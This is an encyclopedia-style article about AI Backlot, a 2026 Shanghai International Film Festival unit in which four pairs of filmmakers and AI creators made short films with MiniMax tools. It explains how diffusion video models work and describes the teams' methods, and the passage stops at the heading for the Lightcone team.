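# AI Backlot: the AI filmmaking experiment at the 2026 Shanghai International Film Festival

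## The festival, the technology and the company before 2026

AI Backlot (AI片场, "AI film set") was a new unit of the 28th Shanghai International Film Festival (SIFF) in June 2026. The festival and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, paired four filmmakers with four creators who specialised in generative AI, and gave each pair a month to make a short film. On 14 and 15 June the pairs worked in public, and visitors could see the films, the failed footage and the instructions the pairs gave the software.

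### The festival

SIFF began in 1993 and takes place every June. Its main prizes are the Golden Goblet Awards, and it also runs a market, forums and several programmes for newcomers. In 2025 it had 3,936 submissions, 79% of them foreign, and 484,981 admissions, according to *Shanghai International Film Festival*, a profile by FIAPF, the international producers' federation that accredits festivals. Jiemian News' *Shanghai International Film Festival opens with record submissions* reports nearly 4,100 submissions from 125 countries and regions for the 2026 edition.

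The China Film Administration, which regulates cinema nationwide, hosts the festival jointly with the state broadcaster China Media Group and the Shanghai municipal government. Some of the coverage of AI Backlot comes from these hosts, since China Media Group includes the television network CCTV and the city government publishes its own news in English.

Chinese coverage often describes SIFF as the country's only "A" festival, a grade given by FIAPF, the International Federation of Film Producers Associations. FIAPF accreditation is voluntary. A festival provides its data and accepts a set of rules, and FIAPF presents accreditation as a guarantee to producers that the festival will respect the interests of their films. FIAPF gives the additional "A" grade to accredited festivals with the highest international impact. Screen Daily reported that it judged impact on submissions, the share of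 foreign films, professional and press attendance, and audience figures. In 2026 it gave the grade to 17 of its 49 accredited festivals, including Cannes, Berlin and Venice. Sundance and Telluride are not accredited.

FIAPF dropped its "A" class about 20 years ago and brought it back only in 2026, though the film trade kept using the term informally in between. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai International Film Festival again recognized as China's only A-festival* (2026) therefore oversimplifies slightly when it describes SIFF as keeping a status it first won in 1994. The grade measures reach and organisation, and FIAPF takes no position on what a festival programmes, so it has no bearing on whether SIFF handled AI well. It does indicate that AI Backlot took place at a large, established festival, where many visitors made their living from older ways of making films.

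### How a video model makes a clip

A generative video model is an AI system that produces short video clips from text, images or other video. Companies keep many details of their models private, but most published designs rely on a method called diffusion, which is easiest to understand from the training. Engineers take a video with a caption, compress it into a smaller block of numbers and mix in random noise. In one common version the noisy block is

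x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

where x is the compressed video, ε is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives x_t, t and the caption, and has to predict ε − x, the direction that leads from the video to the noise. After an enormous number of these exercises it can look at a noisy block and estimate which way a clean video lies.

Making a new clip means travelling in that direction from the noisy end:

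1. The user writes a prompt, the instruction in words ("a woman in a red coat opens a door"), and may add reference images. Other networks convert the words and pictures into numbers that the video model can use.
2. The software fills a block, large enough for the whole clip, with random noise.
3. The model estimates the direction from this noise towards a video that fits the prompt and the images, and the software moves the block a small way along it. It repeats this, often dozens of times. Rough shapes appear first and details later.
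4. A decoder expands the finished block into ordinary frames.

In the usual design, the model works on all the frames of a clip at once, which keeps the coat red from the first second to the last. It divides the clip into small patches and compares every patch with every other, an operation called attention. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. With the compression typical of openly published models, five seconds of video at 24 frames per second and 1280 × 720 pixels comes to about 108,000 patches and nearly 12 billion pairs, in each layer of the network and at each step. Ten seconds means twice as many patches and four times as many pairs. Engineers have found ways to reduce the computation, but long clips still require a lot of it, and models also learn mostly from short shots. In *电影行业离AI制作还有多远？* ("How far is the film industry from AI production?"),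 Xu and Deng (2026) reported for Jiemian News that many models still produced only ten-odd seconds at a time in June 2026.

A seven-minute film therefore needs dozens of separate clips. Normally, nothing carries over from one clip to the next except what the user supplies. Each clip starts from new random noise, and many different faces would fit "a woman in a red coat". Creators narrow the choice with assets, which are reusable reference images of a character, place or object. But a portrait from the front doesn't show the profile, and a picture of a room taken from the doorway doesn't show the wall with the door in it. The model fills in whatever the images leave out, and may do so differently each time. Using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next helps, but it carries over only what that frame shows, including any blur.

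Unwanted changes of this kind, in a face, a costume or a style, are called drift. A related problem is spatial consistency, which means that objects keep their number, place and orientation when the viewpoint changes. A film crew achieves this with almost no effort, because the table is still there when the camera moves. A standard video model has no floor plan. It has learned what rooms tend to look like, which is enough to generate one convincing shot but often not enough to generate a reverse angle that matches it.

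### From 2023 to early 2026

Histories of AI video usually start with a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, which a Reddit user made in March 2023 with ModelScope, a free text-to-video model from Alibaba. The face melts and the hands and pasta run together, and for some time people cited the clip to show what AI video could not do. Li Xinxin, a visual effects student who later took part in AI Backlot, began working with generative tools the same year. She recalled in Yicai's *当AI助力年轻人撬动资本，电影艺术该如何捍卫？* (2026) ("As AI helps the young to leverage capital, how should film art be defended?") that she had to install the software on a local machine and that the results were basically unusable, with six-fingered hands. She put AI aside in 2024.

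The public impression of AI video changed in 2024. In February OpenAI showed Sora, a model that could produce up to a minute of coherent, fairly realistic video. At first people saw examples that OpenAI had selected, and the company released the product to the public only in December, with shorter clips. Chinese companies released their models sooner. Kuaishou, which runs a short-video platform, released Kling in June, and MiniMax followed with Hailuo AI in August.

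Filmmakers who tried the tools for actual scenes were less impressed than people who watched the demonstrations. The director Zhang Chiyu made an AI experiment with several colleagues around this time, and told Yicai that it was nearly impossible to keep a character looking the same or to stage anything slightly complicated. Zhang joked that their artificial intelligence had turned out to be all "artificial" and no intelligence. (In Chinese the word also means "done by hand".)

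Through 2025, individual AI-generated shots improved faster than the way shots fit together. MiniMax released a second video model, Hailuo-02, in June. In the same month, *Generative AI for Film Creation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed recent AI-driven films and the methods behind them. The artists consulted for the survey still wanted better consistency, more control, finer editing and more refined motion. The survey also found that filmmakers were increasingly mixing real footage with generated elements. This is one way around the problem, because an actor on camera supplies the performance that a prompt cannot specify.

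Li returned to AI in the second half of 2025 and found it hard to recognise. In February 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, which accepts text, images, video and sound together as references. Xu and Deng quote a Chinese video blogger with more than ten million followers who tested it and said that the AI that would change the video industry was nearly here, and that this was a bit frightening.

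Much of this evidence is testimony, and Li and Zhang both took part in AI Backlot, Li as a contestant and Zhang as one of its supervising filmmakers. But they had no reason to exaggerate how bad the early tools were, and the surviving clips support their accounts. By the spring of 2026, a good model could produce a shot that many viewers would take for real. Demonstrations of single clips could not show whether a small team could make forty such shots fit together as one film.

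### MiniMax and Hailuo AI

MiniMax develops its own models for text, video, speech and music, and sells products built on them. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* dates the company's founding to December 2021, while MiniMax's Hong Kong listing document gives 2022. Hailuo AI is its platform for generating images and video. The listing document reports 42.3 million Hailuo users by the end of September 2025, probably including some duplicates, and about 311,000 who had paid at least once in the preceding nine months. MiniMax's revenue in those months was US$53.4 million, of which US$17.5 million, or about a third, came from Hailuo. Most of Hailuo's revenue came from subscriptions, and the rest came from top-ups of the prepaid credits that users spend on each generation.

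MiniMax had run an operating loss since it began. In September 2025 Hollywood studios sued it over copyright, and on 9 January 2026 it went public in Hong Kong, raising US$619 million, as AFP reported in *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). In that position, it had an obvious interest in professional filmmakers adopting its tools. It was the festival's partner in AI Backlot and supplied the technology, and it is also one of the main sources on how the event went.

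### Competitions, hackathons and SIFF's earlier attempts

Tong Ying, deputy director of the Shanghai International Film and TV Festival Center, told Yicai that most festivals dealt with AI either by inviting and judging AIGC films or by holding hackathons. AIGC, short for "AI-generated content", is the usual Chinese label for anything made with generative AI. Hackathons come from the software world and have people work intensively on a set theme for a short time.

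The Beijing International Film Festival has had a competitive unit for AIGC films since its 14th edition, in 2024, according to Communication University of China's *Call for Entries*. The jury in such a competition sees the finished film but learns very little about how many clips the maker threw away or which parts a person had to repair by hand.

*MIT AI for Filmmaking Hackathon 2024* (Chongsathapornpong) describes an early hackathon at the MIT Media Lab, where participants made short films about the idea of home over two days in February 2024. In April 2025, MiniMax ran a 24-hour hackathon with New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, which it said brought together more than 2,000 people (MiniMax, 2025). In March 2026, HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, reported on a workshop for another hackathon with the company (HKUST, 2026). A one-day event leaves little time to rewrite a script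 or to find continuity errors that can emerge later in a longer production, such as a room that changes shape.

SIFF's own involvement with AI had grown year by year. In June 2024 its main venue housed a free exhibition of AI work, with a digital avatar and videos from a contest organised by the Shanghai Film Group, a large state-owned studio. The contest asked artists to use AI on figures from Chinese legend such as the Monkey King, and Shanghai Daily's *AI-generated characters in legends shine at film festival* reported over 700 entries. The group's chairman, Wang Jianer, told a festival forum that Sora had come as a shock. AI was still only an exhibit and a subject for speeches, outside the festival proper.

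In 2025 SIFF opened its own competition. SIFF ING, a short-film programme that had existed since 2019, had two tracks that year, AIGC and vertical video, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *SIFF opens with record-breaking premiere rate* (2025). CCTV's *以“电影+科技”为抓手发挥科技赋能优势 服务影视产业结构性升级* (2025), a report on film and technology at the festival, describes a first AIGC unit that invited AI shorts from young creators worldwide, presumably the same track. The report, which quotes no sceptics, also describes a new technology unit in the festival's Sci-Fi Film Week, where filmmakers, academics and executives discussed AI video.

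The AIGC track came a year before AI Backlot, so the common description of AI Backlot as the festival's first AI-focused programme, used in Sixth Tone's *At the Shanghai Film Festival, AI Gets Its Mainstream Break*, is wrong, or at least imprecise. Before AI Backlot, SIFF had no programme about making AI films and no settled view of how to judge them. Wu's *From Innovation to Regulation* (2025) compared the Shanghai and Beijing festivals with Cannes and Berlin, and found the Chinese festivals still exploratory, with little clarity about authorship or responsibility. In City News Service's *Shanghai Film Festival Launches AI Filmmaking Lab to Test Real Production Workflows* (2026), Tong said that festivals "should no longer remain at the level of discussion and opinion".

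The vertical-video track, the other half of SIFF ING 2025, did not involve AI, but its format was a closer model for AI Backlot. Under the festival's published rules, the organisers would choose 12 finalists based on their earlier work and group them into six pairs. Each pair would then shoot and finish a film of two to ten minutes on site during the festival.

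## The open call, the teams and the partners, March to May 2026

AI Backlot paired people who had not worked together, as SIFF's vertical-video track had done in 2025. This time, however, the finalists chose their own partners and had a month to finish a film, rather than the length of the festival.

### From the call to the first day of production

SIFF opened a 43-day call for applicants in March 2026. Nearly 500 filmmakers and AI creators from seven countries and regions applied, and more than 60% of them were born in the 1990s or 2000s, according to Wenhui Daily's *转型期的全球影视产业，如何链接未来* (2026) ("How can a global film industry in transition connect with the future?"). Several rounds of selection left 22 finalists. The call closed on 12 April at the earliest, so the selectors had at most a month before the finalists met on 12 May.

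At that meeting the finalists introduced themselves, talked to one another in rotation and then pitched in groups, according to Sun's *“AI片场”探索“1+1”的答案* (2026) ("AI Backlot explores the answer to 'one plus one'") in Xinmin Evening News. They had two hours to find someone whose ideas and skills suited their own. Shanghai Observer's *“AI片场”单元* (2026) ("The AI Backlot unit") calls the meeting a "blind date" and quotes a guest who compared it to online couples meeting in person for the first time.

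The matching process produced four teams on the afternoon of 13 May, and the festival announced the start of production the same day at a library in Lingang, a development zone on the south-eastern edge of Shanghai. City News Service dates the start of production to 12 May, probably because the matching began that day.

Lingang's digital character, α-lin, presented the brief at the ceremony. There was no set story, but the films had to convey "true feelings" and, according to Sixth Tone, run for more than five minutes.

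Readers can easily get these dates wrong from English sources. The PR Newswire release *SIFF Launches "AI BACKLOT"* (2026) is dated 19 June and announces that SIFF "has unveiled" the unit. By then the call was about three months old, the films had premiered, and the public days had ended on the 15th. The English names also vary. Sixth Tone writes "AI Studio", and China.org.cn's *Shanghai film festival debuts AI filmmaking unit* (2026) calls the pairing part of the programme the "Hyperimage Peaking Challenge".

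Reports also disagree about how many people were in the teams. Wenhui Daily, Sixth Tone and *Shanghai Int'l Film Festival Launches AI Film Studio* (Tang, 2026) put all 22 finalists into the four teams, which would mean five or six people in each. Shanghai Observer names eight people, two per team, and the festival itself describes the format as "1+1". Eight is almost certainly right. Sun and City News Service say only that the 22 reached the final stage, and Shanghai Observer reports that the four teams won their places after a final pitch. Tong Ying of the festival centre later told China.org.cn that five finalist teams were interested in starting businesses in Shanghai, one more than the number that made films. The other 14 finalists presumably did not get to make a film.

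### The four pairs

| Team | Chinese name | Filmmaker | AI creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle Kids | 自行车上的小屁孩儿 | Hou Zuxin | Mark Wachholz |
| Lightcone | 光锥 | Huang Lei | Wu Hankun |
| N.I. | 能工智人 | Wang Ze | Li Xinxin |
| Tri-Head | 三头怪 | Yu Xi | Li Zheyan |

The press release lists the four team names as film titles, but according to Jiefang Daily's *上影节首推全新单元* ("SIFF launches a new unit", 2026), N.I.'s film was *愿力司* (roughly "The Bureau of Wishes") and Bicycle Kids' was *活下来的碎片* ("Fragments That Survived"). The release also describes all four teams as "cross-border", but only Bicycle Kids clearly was; N.I. worked between Beijing and Suzhou.

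Bicycle Kids brought together Hou, a director and screenwriter who also makes documentaries, and Wachholz, a German who had written novels and made games before turning to AI three years earlier. Wachholz told Jiefang Daily that AI had offered a way to turn ideas into films. The next step, Wachholz said, was to work with "real" film people and enter a more traditional festival, and SIFF's call came at the right moment.

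Huang Lei of Lightcone applied out of worry about the film business. He had studied directing at the Beijing Film Academy and been nominated for best director in SIFF's Asian New Talent awards, but he told Yicai that many of his colleagues were struggling to get film projects through, and that some of his friends had begun to teach themselves AI so that they could keep making things. When the tools took off in the second half of 2025, he felt that he had fallen behind, and he applied soon after the call opened. Cover News' *走进AI片场打开另一种可能性* (2026) ("Into AI Backlot, opening another possibility") reports that his partner Wu is an actor who had appeared in the fantasy epic *Creation of the Gods* and had won several international prizes for AI work.

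N.I. was the youngest pair, with both members born after 2000. Its Chinese name swaps the first and last characters of the word for artificial intelligence, so it reads something like "skilled worker, *Homo sapiens*". Wang was a live-action director who had never made animation, because he couldn't draw. Li, the visual effects student who gave up on AI in 2024, had since won the overall title in an AIGC competition and set up an animation studio.

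The sources contain much less about Tri-Head ("three-headed monster"). Yu is a professional screenwriter, Li Zheyan is an AI creator, and Shanghai Observer describes their approach as the more hardcore, experimental one.

The categories of "filmmaker" and "AI creator" therefore overlapped from the start. Wu could act, and Li Xinxin had studied visual effects as part of a film degree. This probably helped the films, but it makes it harder to tell which partner contributed which skills. Huang Lei was anxious about AI, but the call attracted only people willing to use it, so the four filmmakers don't represent the range of opinion in their profession.

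### Supervisors and observers

The festival gave the title of initiator to Huang Jianxin, a veteran director and dean of the School of Film at Xiamen University. He told an audience at AI Backlot that many years ago he had made an absurd film about people and intelligent machines. This is presumably *Dislocation* (1986), in which an official builds a robot double to sit through his meetings. His advice on AI was "don't deify it, and don't be afraid of it". He also gave the main argument for the unit's format, telling Shanghai Observer that AI was still far from the stage where people should look only at the finished work.

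Huang led a panel of four supervisors, who advised the pairs on visual expression, technical questions and industry practice:

- Gong Bo heads the China Research Institute of Film Science and Technology, a post given in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai film festival opens on June 12* (2026).
- Mu Deyuan is a cinematographer.
- Yu Baimei is a director and screenwriter who studied computer science. His graduation project, some thirty years ago, had to do with AI.
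- Zhang Chiyu is the director whose own AI experiment had gone badly two years before. In 2026 he was making an animated feature based on the game *Honor of Kings*.

The panel had reservations about AI. Yu in particular, who liked AI and taught friends to use it, did not think it was ready for cinemas.

Gong could use the results in his professional work. At a festival forum on 12 June, he said that China was leading work on AI in film at the International Organization for Standardization and was preparing its own standards. The first task was to decide how to label AIGC, and questions of training data and production quality would follow. IT时代网's *上影节科技论坛共探AI影视变革* (2026) ("SIFF technology forum explores how AI is changing film") reports his remarks and discloses some AI assistance in its writing.

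The School of Theater, Film and Television at the Communication University of China, in Beijing, provided the academic observers. They were to follow the four pairs for the whole month and publish an observation report on 14 June, the day of the premiere. They must have written much of it while the pairs were still working, with little time to compare the finished films. They may well have known at least one of their subjects, because Li Xinxin was a master's student at the same school. The observers were therefore not entirely independent of the teams, though this doesn't discredit their report.

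### What the pairs had to record

The pairs had to document their workflow, who did which job, the main decisions, the budget and the material they threw away. According to Sun, the organisers hoped to learn from these records whether writing prompts changes a screenwriter's work, how a director chooses between many versions of the same shot, and how to create a feeling of camerawork without a camera. They also wanted to know whether AI makes a film cheaper or only moves the costs elsewhere, how a team should divide its work and money, and what it can sell.

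Tong told Yicai that finding problems and talented people might be worth more than producing one AI hit. In the same spirit, the festival did not run a contest or have a jury score the films, though it gave out two honours at the premiere.

The most useful part of this design was the rejected material, because nobody can tell what a shot really costs without counting the failures.

The design was weaker as an experiment, which is what the organisers often called it. Every team had one filmmaker and one AI creator. There was no pair of filmmakers, no AI creator working alone and no ordinary film crew with the same brief, so the results couldn't show how much the pairing itself contributed. All four teams also used the sponsor's tools as their main platform. Four films made this way can show what is possible and where people got stuck, but not what is typical.

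Yicai reports that N.I. had an ample supply of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, and that this let the pair experiment freely. A team that paid full price for every attempt would probably have stopped sooner, so the budgets should be read with care.

### What the partners stood to gain

AI Backlot let SIFF take a position on AI without declaring itself for or against it. Xinmin Weekly (2026) presented the unit as part of an "A" festival's duty to explore where cinema is going. Rivalry with other festivals also played some part. A doctoral student in film management who was watching the teams told Jiefang Daily that FIAPF's new grading would make festivals compete harder, and that Shanghai could set itself apart by embracing AI while traditional festivals rejected it. The unit also suited SIFF because the festival already put much of its effort into discovering newcomers.

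*Shanghai International Film Festival launches AI project* (Zhang Kun, 2026, China Daily) reports that MiniMax organised the unit jointly with SIFF. In return for its technology, MiniMax got four teams of demanding users for a month. Its vice-president Yan Yijun said at the 12 June forum that user feedback is the most important basis for improving a model. The company also used the public days to launch MiniMax Hub, a new product the teams had used during production. The project also let MiniMax, which Hollywood studios were suing, appear beside some of the best-known names in Chinese film. Because the company had these interests in the project, the participants' accounts are a better guide to its difficulties than MiniMax's own.

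ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker, had a smaller part as the official computer supplier. It showed its ProArt machines, a line for creative professionals, in the areas where visitors could try the tools. Its representative Zheng Wei told the forum that creators needed AI that was more obedient, not more powerful, and hardware that responded within seconds so that they did not lose their train of thought. However, Hailuo generates video on remote servers, so a fast local computer helps with editing but does little to shorten the wait for a clip.

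### Lingang, Songjiang and the city's policy

Lingang, the unit's "industry partner", wanted to attract small companies. On 25 March 2026, in the same month that SIFF opened its call, Lingang's administration (2026) issued *临港新片区发展“超级个体”经济的若干措施* ("Measures to develop the 'super individual' economy"). A "super individual" here is a business that relies on AI and generally has no more than ten people. By 2028, Lingang wants to have more than 1,000 of these businesses with their own technical skills, and to bring in 10,000 people to start or join new ventures. Digital culture is one of the fields it favours.

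Two people who can make an animated film between Beijing and Suzhou are close to the kind of creators this policy is aimed at. AI Backlot's exhibition included a display of "super individuals". Huang Jianxin told China.org.cn that big film companies used to fill the booths at the festival, and now there were many individual creators.

The Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang unveils policies to advance digital culture industry* (2026) describes 15 policies that run until the end of 2027, which include funding of up to 10 million yuan (US$1.43 million) for digital culture services that expand abroad. The English press release says these policies supported AI Backlot but doesn't give an amount.

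Shanghai was already subsidising AI. In July 2025 the city's economy and informatization commission (2025) announced *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* ("Measures to further expand the use of AI"), which offered companies in any industry vouchers worth 1 billion yuan in total. Of this, 600 million was for computing power, 300 million for using AI models and 100 million for training data. A company that builds on somebody else's model can recover up to half the value of its contract, with a cap of 5 million yuan.

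In May 2026, while the four pairs were at work, Shanghai introduced support for the use of AI in micro-dramas, which are online series with very short episodes, usually watched on phones. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026) describes AI-generated content as a core driver of the business. The measures, *上海市加快推进人工智能赋能微短剧高质量发展的若干措施* (2026), offer up to 3 million yuan for an outstanding series, and 50% more for one that improves the city's image or brings in visitors and shoppers. Developers of AI agents for micro-dramas can get up to 10 million yuan. The skills the pairs were practising, such as keeping a character's face the same for several minutes, are as useful in micro-dramas as in cinema.

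Songjiang, a district in the south-west of Shanghai, is home to the Shanghai High-Tech Films and Televisions City. On 12 June, the festival's opening day, the district launched a "Technology Creation and Fabrication Unit" there in front of more than 300 guests. The unit was separate from AI Backlot and much more openly commercial. *Shanghai Film Fest Launches Tech Unit, Reveals AI Industry Push* lists five service platforms, for copyright trading, interactive short dramas, content incubation, AI production and film tourism, along with the first investments of a film technology fund and a series of cooperation agreements.

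Fang Shizhong, who directs the Shanghai Film Bureau and holds a senior post in the city's Party propaganda department, named three priorities at the launch: a stronger industry built on AI and ultra-high-definition tools, new kinds of cinematic beauty, and responsible use of AI that does not override artistic judgement. At the forum immediately afterwards, where Gong, Yan and Zheng spoke, Quji Xiaojiang, who runs AI production at the film company Bona, was less satisfied with what the technology companies had delivered so far. She said the main obstacle to making films with AI on an industrial scale was that nobody had yet built a large model specifically for the film industry.

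## How the four films were made, May to June 2026

The pairs started on 13 May with no story and had about a month to finish. Sun Bin, deputy dean of the university school that observed them, told Jiefang Daily that the work included writing and fact-checking a script, building assets, writing prompts over and over, choosing among the results, correcting drift and spatial errors, and then editing. The four teams put their effort into very different parts of this work.

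The teams worked mainly in MiniMax Hub, where a user describes a task in conversation and an AI agent divides it into steps, gathers the files and runs models for pictures, video, sound or music. Shanghai Observer reports that the teams used Hub throughout, from script ideas and storyboards to sound design and colour grading. This can't be true of every team, because N.I. drew no storyboard and Lightcone mixed its sound without AI.

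Much of the detail comes from interviews and from two summaries of the observation report: China.com.cn's *解读《AI影像融合创制行业观察报告》* (2026) ("Understanding the observation report") and IT时代网's *上海国际电影节"AI片场"观察报告* (2026) ("The AI Backlot observation report"). The second uses "we" for the organisers, so they probably wrote it. But both summaries describe failures as well as successes, in fairly specific terms.

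### N.I.: an animation without a storyboard

*愿力司* ("The Bureau of Wishes") is a seven-minute animation that begins in heaven, where the Jade Maiden, a minor immortal, works at the bureau and strictly follows the rules. When she receives a prayer from a mother asking for her own small daughter to die, she breaks the rules and goes down to earth to find out why, according to Yicai.

The story depends on whether an audience can feel anything for the mother, Azhi. Li Xinxin wanted to keep the harsher original idea, but Wang Ze worried that viewers could not identify with a woman who makes such a wish. After several rounds of discussion, they kept the tragedy but did not have the story forcibly reverse life and death, which might have raised ethical objections.

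Wang wrote the first draft of the script, and Li, who had come as the AI specialist, revised it. They took turns revising it through five or six versions. According to IT时代网, Li rewrote the script from Wang's draft, and her version became the final one. Wang, who had never made animation, decided how many seconds each shot should last, how the characters should move and which aperture to specify in the prompts. Naming a wide aperture in a prompt tends to produce a blurred background, even though a video model has no lens.

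The script took one or two weeks, and the animation another one or two. Li was in Beijing and Wang in Suzhou, so they worked online from a shared library of assets. They settled the characters and all the locations first, then both generated video from the same reference images so that the Jade Maiden would look the same in each other's shots.

#### Finding a style

Before they had usable assets, Li and Wang ran 50 to 60 style tests, and the main characters went through many versions. They ended up with backgrounds in a two-dimensional ink-wash style and figures that look three-dimensional. The backgrounds may have helped with consistency. Ink wash leaves large areas empty or vague, so viewers are less likely to notice a small change between shots than in a realistic room.

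The filmmakers ran so many tests partly because the models kept producing the same look. China.com.cn reports that faces tended towards a Disney-like structure and surfaces towards Hollywood realism, whatever the setting of the story. The observers attributed this to the training data. That is plausible, although video companies rarely publish their data, so outsiders can't check. A model learns which pictures usually go with which words, and many pictures of young women in 3D animation come from Disney or from studios that imitate it. A prompt about a Chinese immortal changes the robe and the hair but doesn't specify the size of the eyes or the shape of the chin, so the model fills these in with what is most common. Companies also often adjust their models to produce pictures that test users like, which may narrow the range further.

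A more detailed description helps only up to a point, because faces are hard to describe precisely. Reference images are more exact, but they can have the same bias if a model generated them too. Li told Cover News that professional AI animation therefore still needs a concept artist to draw the original designs that the software works from, even though people could learn to use the tools in a few hours.

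Acting was harder to control than appearance. Li said that prompts could not match the accuracy of performance transfer, in which software applies a filmed actor's movements to a character, so the pair had to describe each performance in great detail. Wang found that the model filled any gap in their instructions with something of its own. He came to think it was best to restrict the model a little but leave some room, since the unplanned results were occasionally good.

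#### Joining two clips

The most difficult scene had three characters who moved around and showed different emotions at the same time. It was too long for a single clip, so a second clip of 15 seconds had to continue from the first, with everyone in the right place and the right mood. Xu and Deng describe how Wang dealt with it:

1. He took a screenshot from the first clip and gave it to the model as a reference for the second.
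2. The screenshot was slightly blurred, and the second clip came out blurrier still.
3. He converted the screenshot into black-and-white line art, which showed only the composition.
4. From the line art he generated a new, clean picture in the style of the film.
5. He used that picture to generate the second clip, and the quality improved.

A single frame of video is usually softer than a still image, because movement blurs it and compression removes fine detail. The model cannot distinguish this softness from an intended look, so it reproduces the screenshot's blur in the next clip and adds more. The losses compound from clip to clip. If each join kept 90% of the fine detail, five joins would leave 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

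Line art interrupts this because it has no texture, colour or focus to deteriorate. Its outlines show where the three people are standing and how large they are in the frame. The assets and the prompt then supply the faces, the costumes and the ink-wash style again. People have guided image generators with outlines since about 2023, but here the outlines solved the problem of deterioration between clips.

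A line drawing doesn't show the lighting, or how fast and in which direction a character was walking. If a character is halfway through a gesture when the first clip ends, the prompt has to describe the rest of it. Xu and Deng write only that the picture improved, and they still had trouble with indoor scenes, where details ran together in what they called "cream shots".

The drawings probably also helped keep the characters in position. Wang told Cover News that when they changed the plot and regenerated a shot, the characters' positions could change too. An outline holds those positions in place while the user alters something else. On 15 June, Wang also recommended the technique to a visitor who had asked how to stop generated pictures from becoming "dirty".

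#### Editing while generating

In ordinary 3D animation, artists build the models, add materials and textures, and animate the figures, largely in that order. Because early mistakes are expensive to correct later, directors plan the film in a storyboard, a series of drawings that shows each shot, before most of the work begins.

For N.I., Li and Wang skipped the storyboard drawings. Once they had a final script and shared assets, they planned the shots in their heads and started generating clips, editing as they went. When they saw on the editing timeline that two clips did not fit together, or that a scene needed a closer view, they generated another clip. They used the clips themselves to make decisions during editing that a storyboard would have settled in advance.

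Keeping the plan only in the director's head works for two people who talk constantly, and Wang had directed live-action films and was used to thinking in shots. A team of twenty could not work this way. Even for N.I., the scene with three characters was the kind for which a drawn plan is useful. Wang's line art partly served this purpose, but he made it after the first clip, when the positions were already fixed. The observers suggested that future films use drawings for the important scenes and spatial relations and allow more freedom elsewhere.

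For the music, Wang gave the software a piece of audio to guide the style, and it produced a track in well under a minute. If he didn't like the track, he generated another. A person then mixed the sound. The pair also added dialogue and voices and corrected the colour before exporting the film.

#### What 25 generations means

In its account of N.I.'s method, China.com.cn reports that the creators needed 25 or more generations to get a usable version of some key shots. It concludes that the shooting ratio had expanded enormously from traditional film's 5:1 to 15:1. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the figure of 25 is for the hardest shots and the traditional ratio is for whole films.

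For a film made from clips, the ratio is

R = (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + …) / (u₁ + u₂ + …)

where n is the number of generations for a shot, d the length of each generated clip and u the number of seconds that end up in the film. Suppose that a tenth of a seven-minute film needed 25 generations per shot, that the rest needed four, and that the editor used each chosen clip in full. The ratio for the whole film would be 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.1, near the bottom of the traditional range. If the rest needed fifteen, it would be 16, just above the top. The figure of 25 fits either case.

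The real ratio also depends on how much of each clip the editor uses. Someone who generates 15 seconds and keeps five has a ratio of 3:1 after a single attempt. Difficult live-action shots can also take dozens of takes, which an average doesn't show. A fair comparison would require dividing the total length of everything N.I. generated by seven minutes.

Wang and Li had to watch 25 versions of the same few seconds and choose the least flawed, whereas a director on a set tries to get one good take and perhaps one more for safety. China.com.cn describes the chosen clip as only "relatively" acceptable, so some flaws presumably remain in the finished film.

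### Tri-Head: research, assets and three similar faces

Yu Xi and Li Zheyan's film is the hardest to identify. Shanghai Observer and Jiefang Daily name the team but don't give a title. Accounts of the pair's work mention an underwater scene with three characters but don't describe the plot. They give more detail about the stages before any video was made.

Both partners had experience with film production and AI. Yu was stronger in writing, scene analysis and research, while Li Zheyan was stronger in turning the results into images the pair could generate and revise. According to the observers, this background meant neither had to explain the basics to the other, and they could start on specific problems quickly.

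Yu used AI for research. He said in IT时代网 that he used to spend perhaps three months reading for a project, and that with AI he could do the first round in less than a month. He must have meant his work in general, since the pairs had only a month to make their films. He added that a writer has to check the AI's research by looking up the sources and judging their reliability, asking the AI to trace where its statements came from, or giving it trusted sources at the start and comparing them.

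He was less impressed by its ideas, which he called the average of existing material. Li Zheyan got around this by asking a language model for every possible course of action in a scene, however extreme or implausible. Many of the answers were absurd, and Li did not expect to use them as they stood, but they helped give a vague idea some direction. The method works because a bad suggestion takes almost no work to discard at this stage, while a change of direction after the assets and clips are made means redoing them.

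The pair then made those assets, and said they were preparing assets more than generating images. Unstable references for a character lead to drift, and an inaccurate reference for a place can make it unbelievable even when the movement in the clip is perfectly smooth. Yu explained at one of the festival's workshops that a single generated picture contains decisions that would normally come from the camera, art, lighting, costume and make-up departments. In a team of two, the person who writes the prompt has to make those decisions.

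Yu also insisted that the prompt is not a new kind of script. In a script, a woman might find a letter and hide it. The prompt for that moment must also specify her appearance, the light, the visual style, the shape of the frame and any model settings, but it may leave out why the letter matters. A pair that began with prompts could produce attractive shots without knowing what the woman wanted. Tri-Head therefore wrote the script first and then turned it into prompts.

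When the assets were corrected, the picture tended to get blurrier with each edit, and a request to change one detail could lead the model to overlook others. The blur was similar to that in N.I.'s clips but appeared one stage earlier. Generating a new image is therefore worthwhile when the old one would need several repairs, though the new image may show a different face.

The supervisors found the most serious fault in the underwater scene, where the three characters looked so alike that viewers could not tell them apart. The tendency towards typical faces that N.I. had met in its style tests could also have caused this, because a model that gives similarly described characters the most likely face will make them look nearly the same. Water probably made it worse, since it dims colours and moves the hair and clothes that viewers normally use to recognise people.

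The supervisors treated the faces as a storytelling problem. If viewers don't know who is speaking or who is in danger, they misread the scene, however beautiful it is. The makers may not notice, because after weeks of looking at the characters they know who is who. A team can give each character a distinct outline or one strong colour, or use fewer close-ups and tell the scene through action. The observers mention this last option as an example of what an experienced adviser can contribute. All three are old animation techniques, and they work best when the team decides on them before making the assets.

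### Lightcone: real actors and an unreliable room

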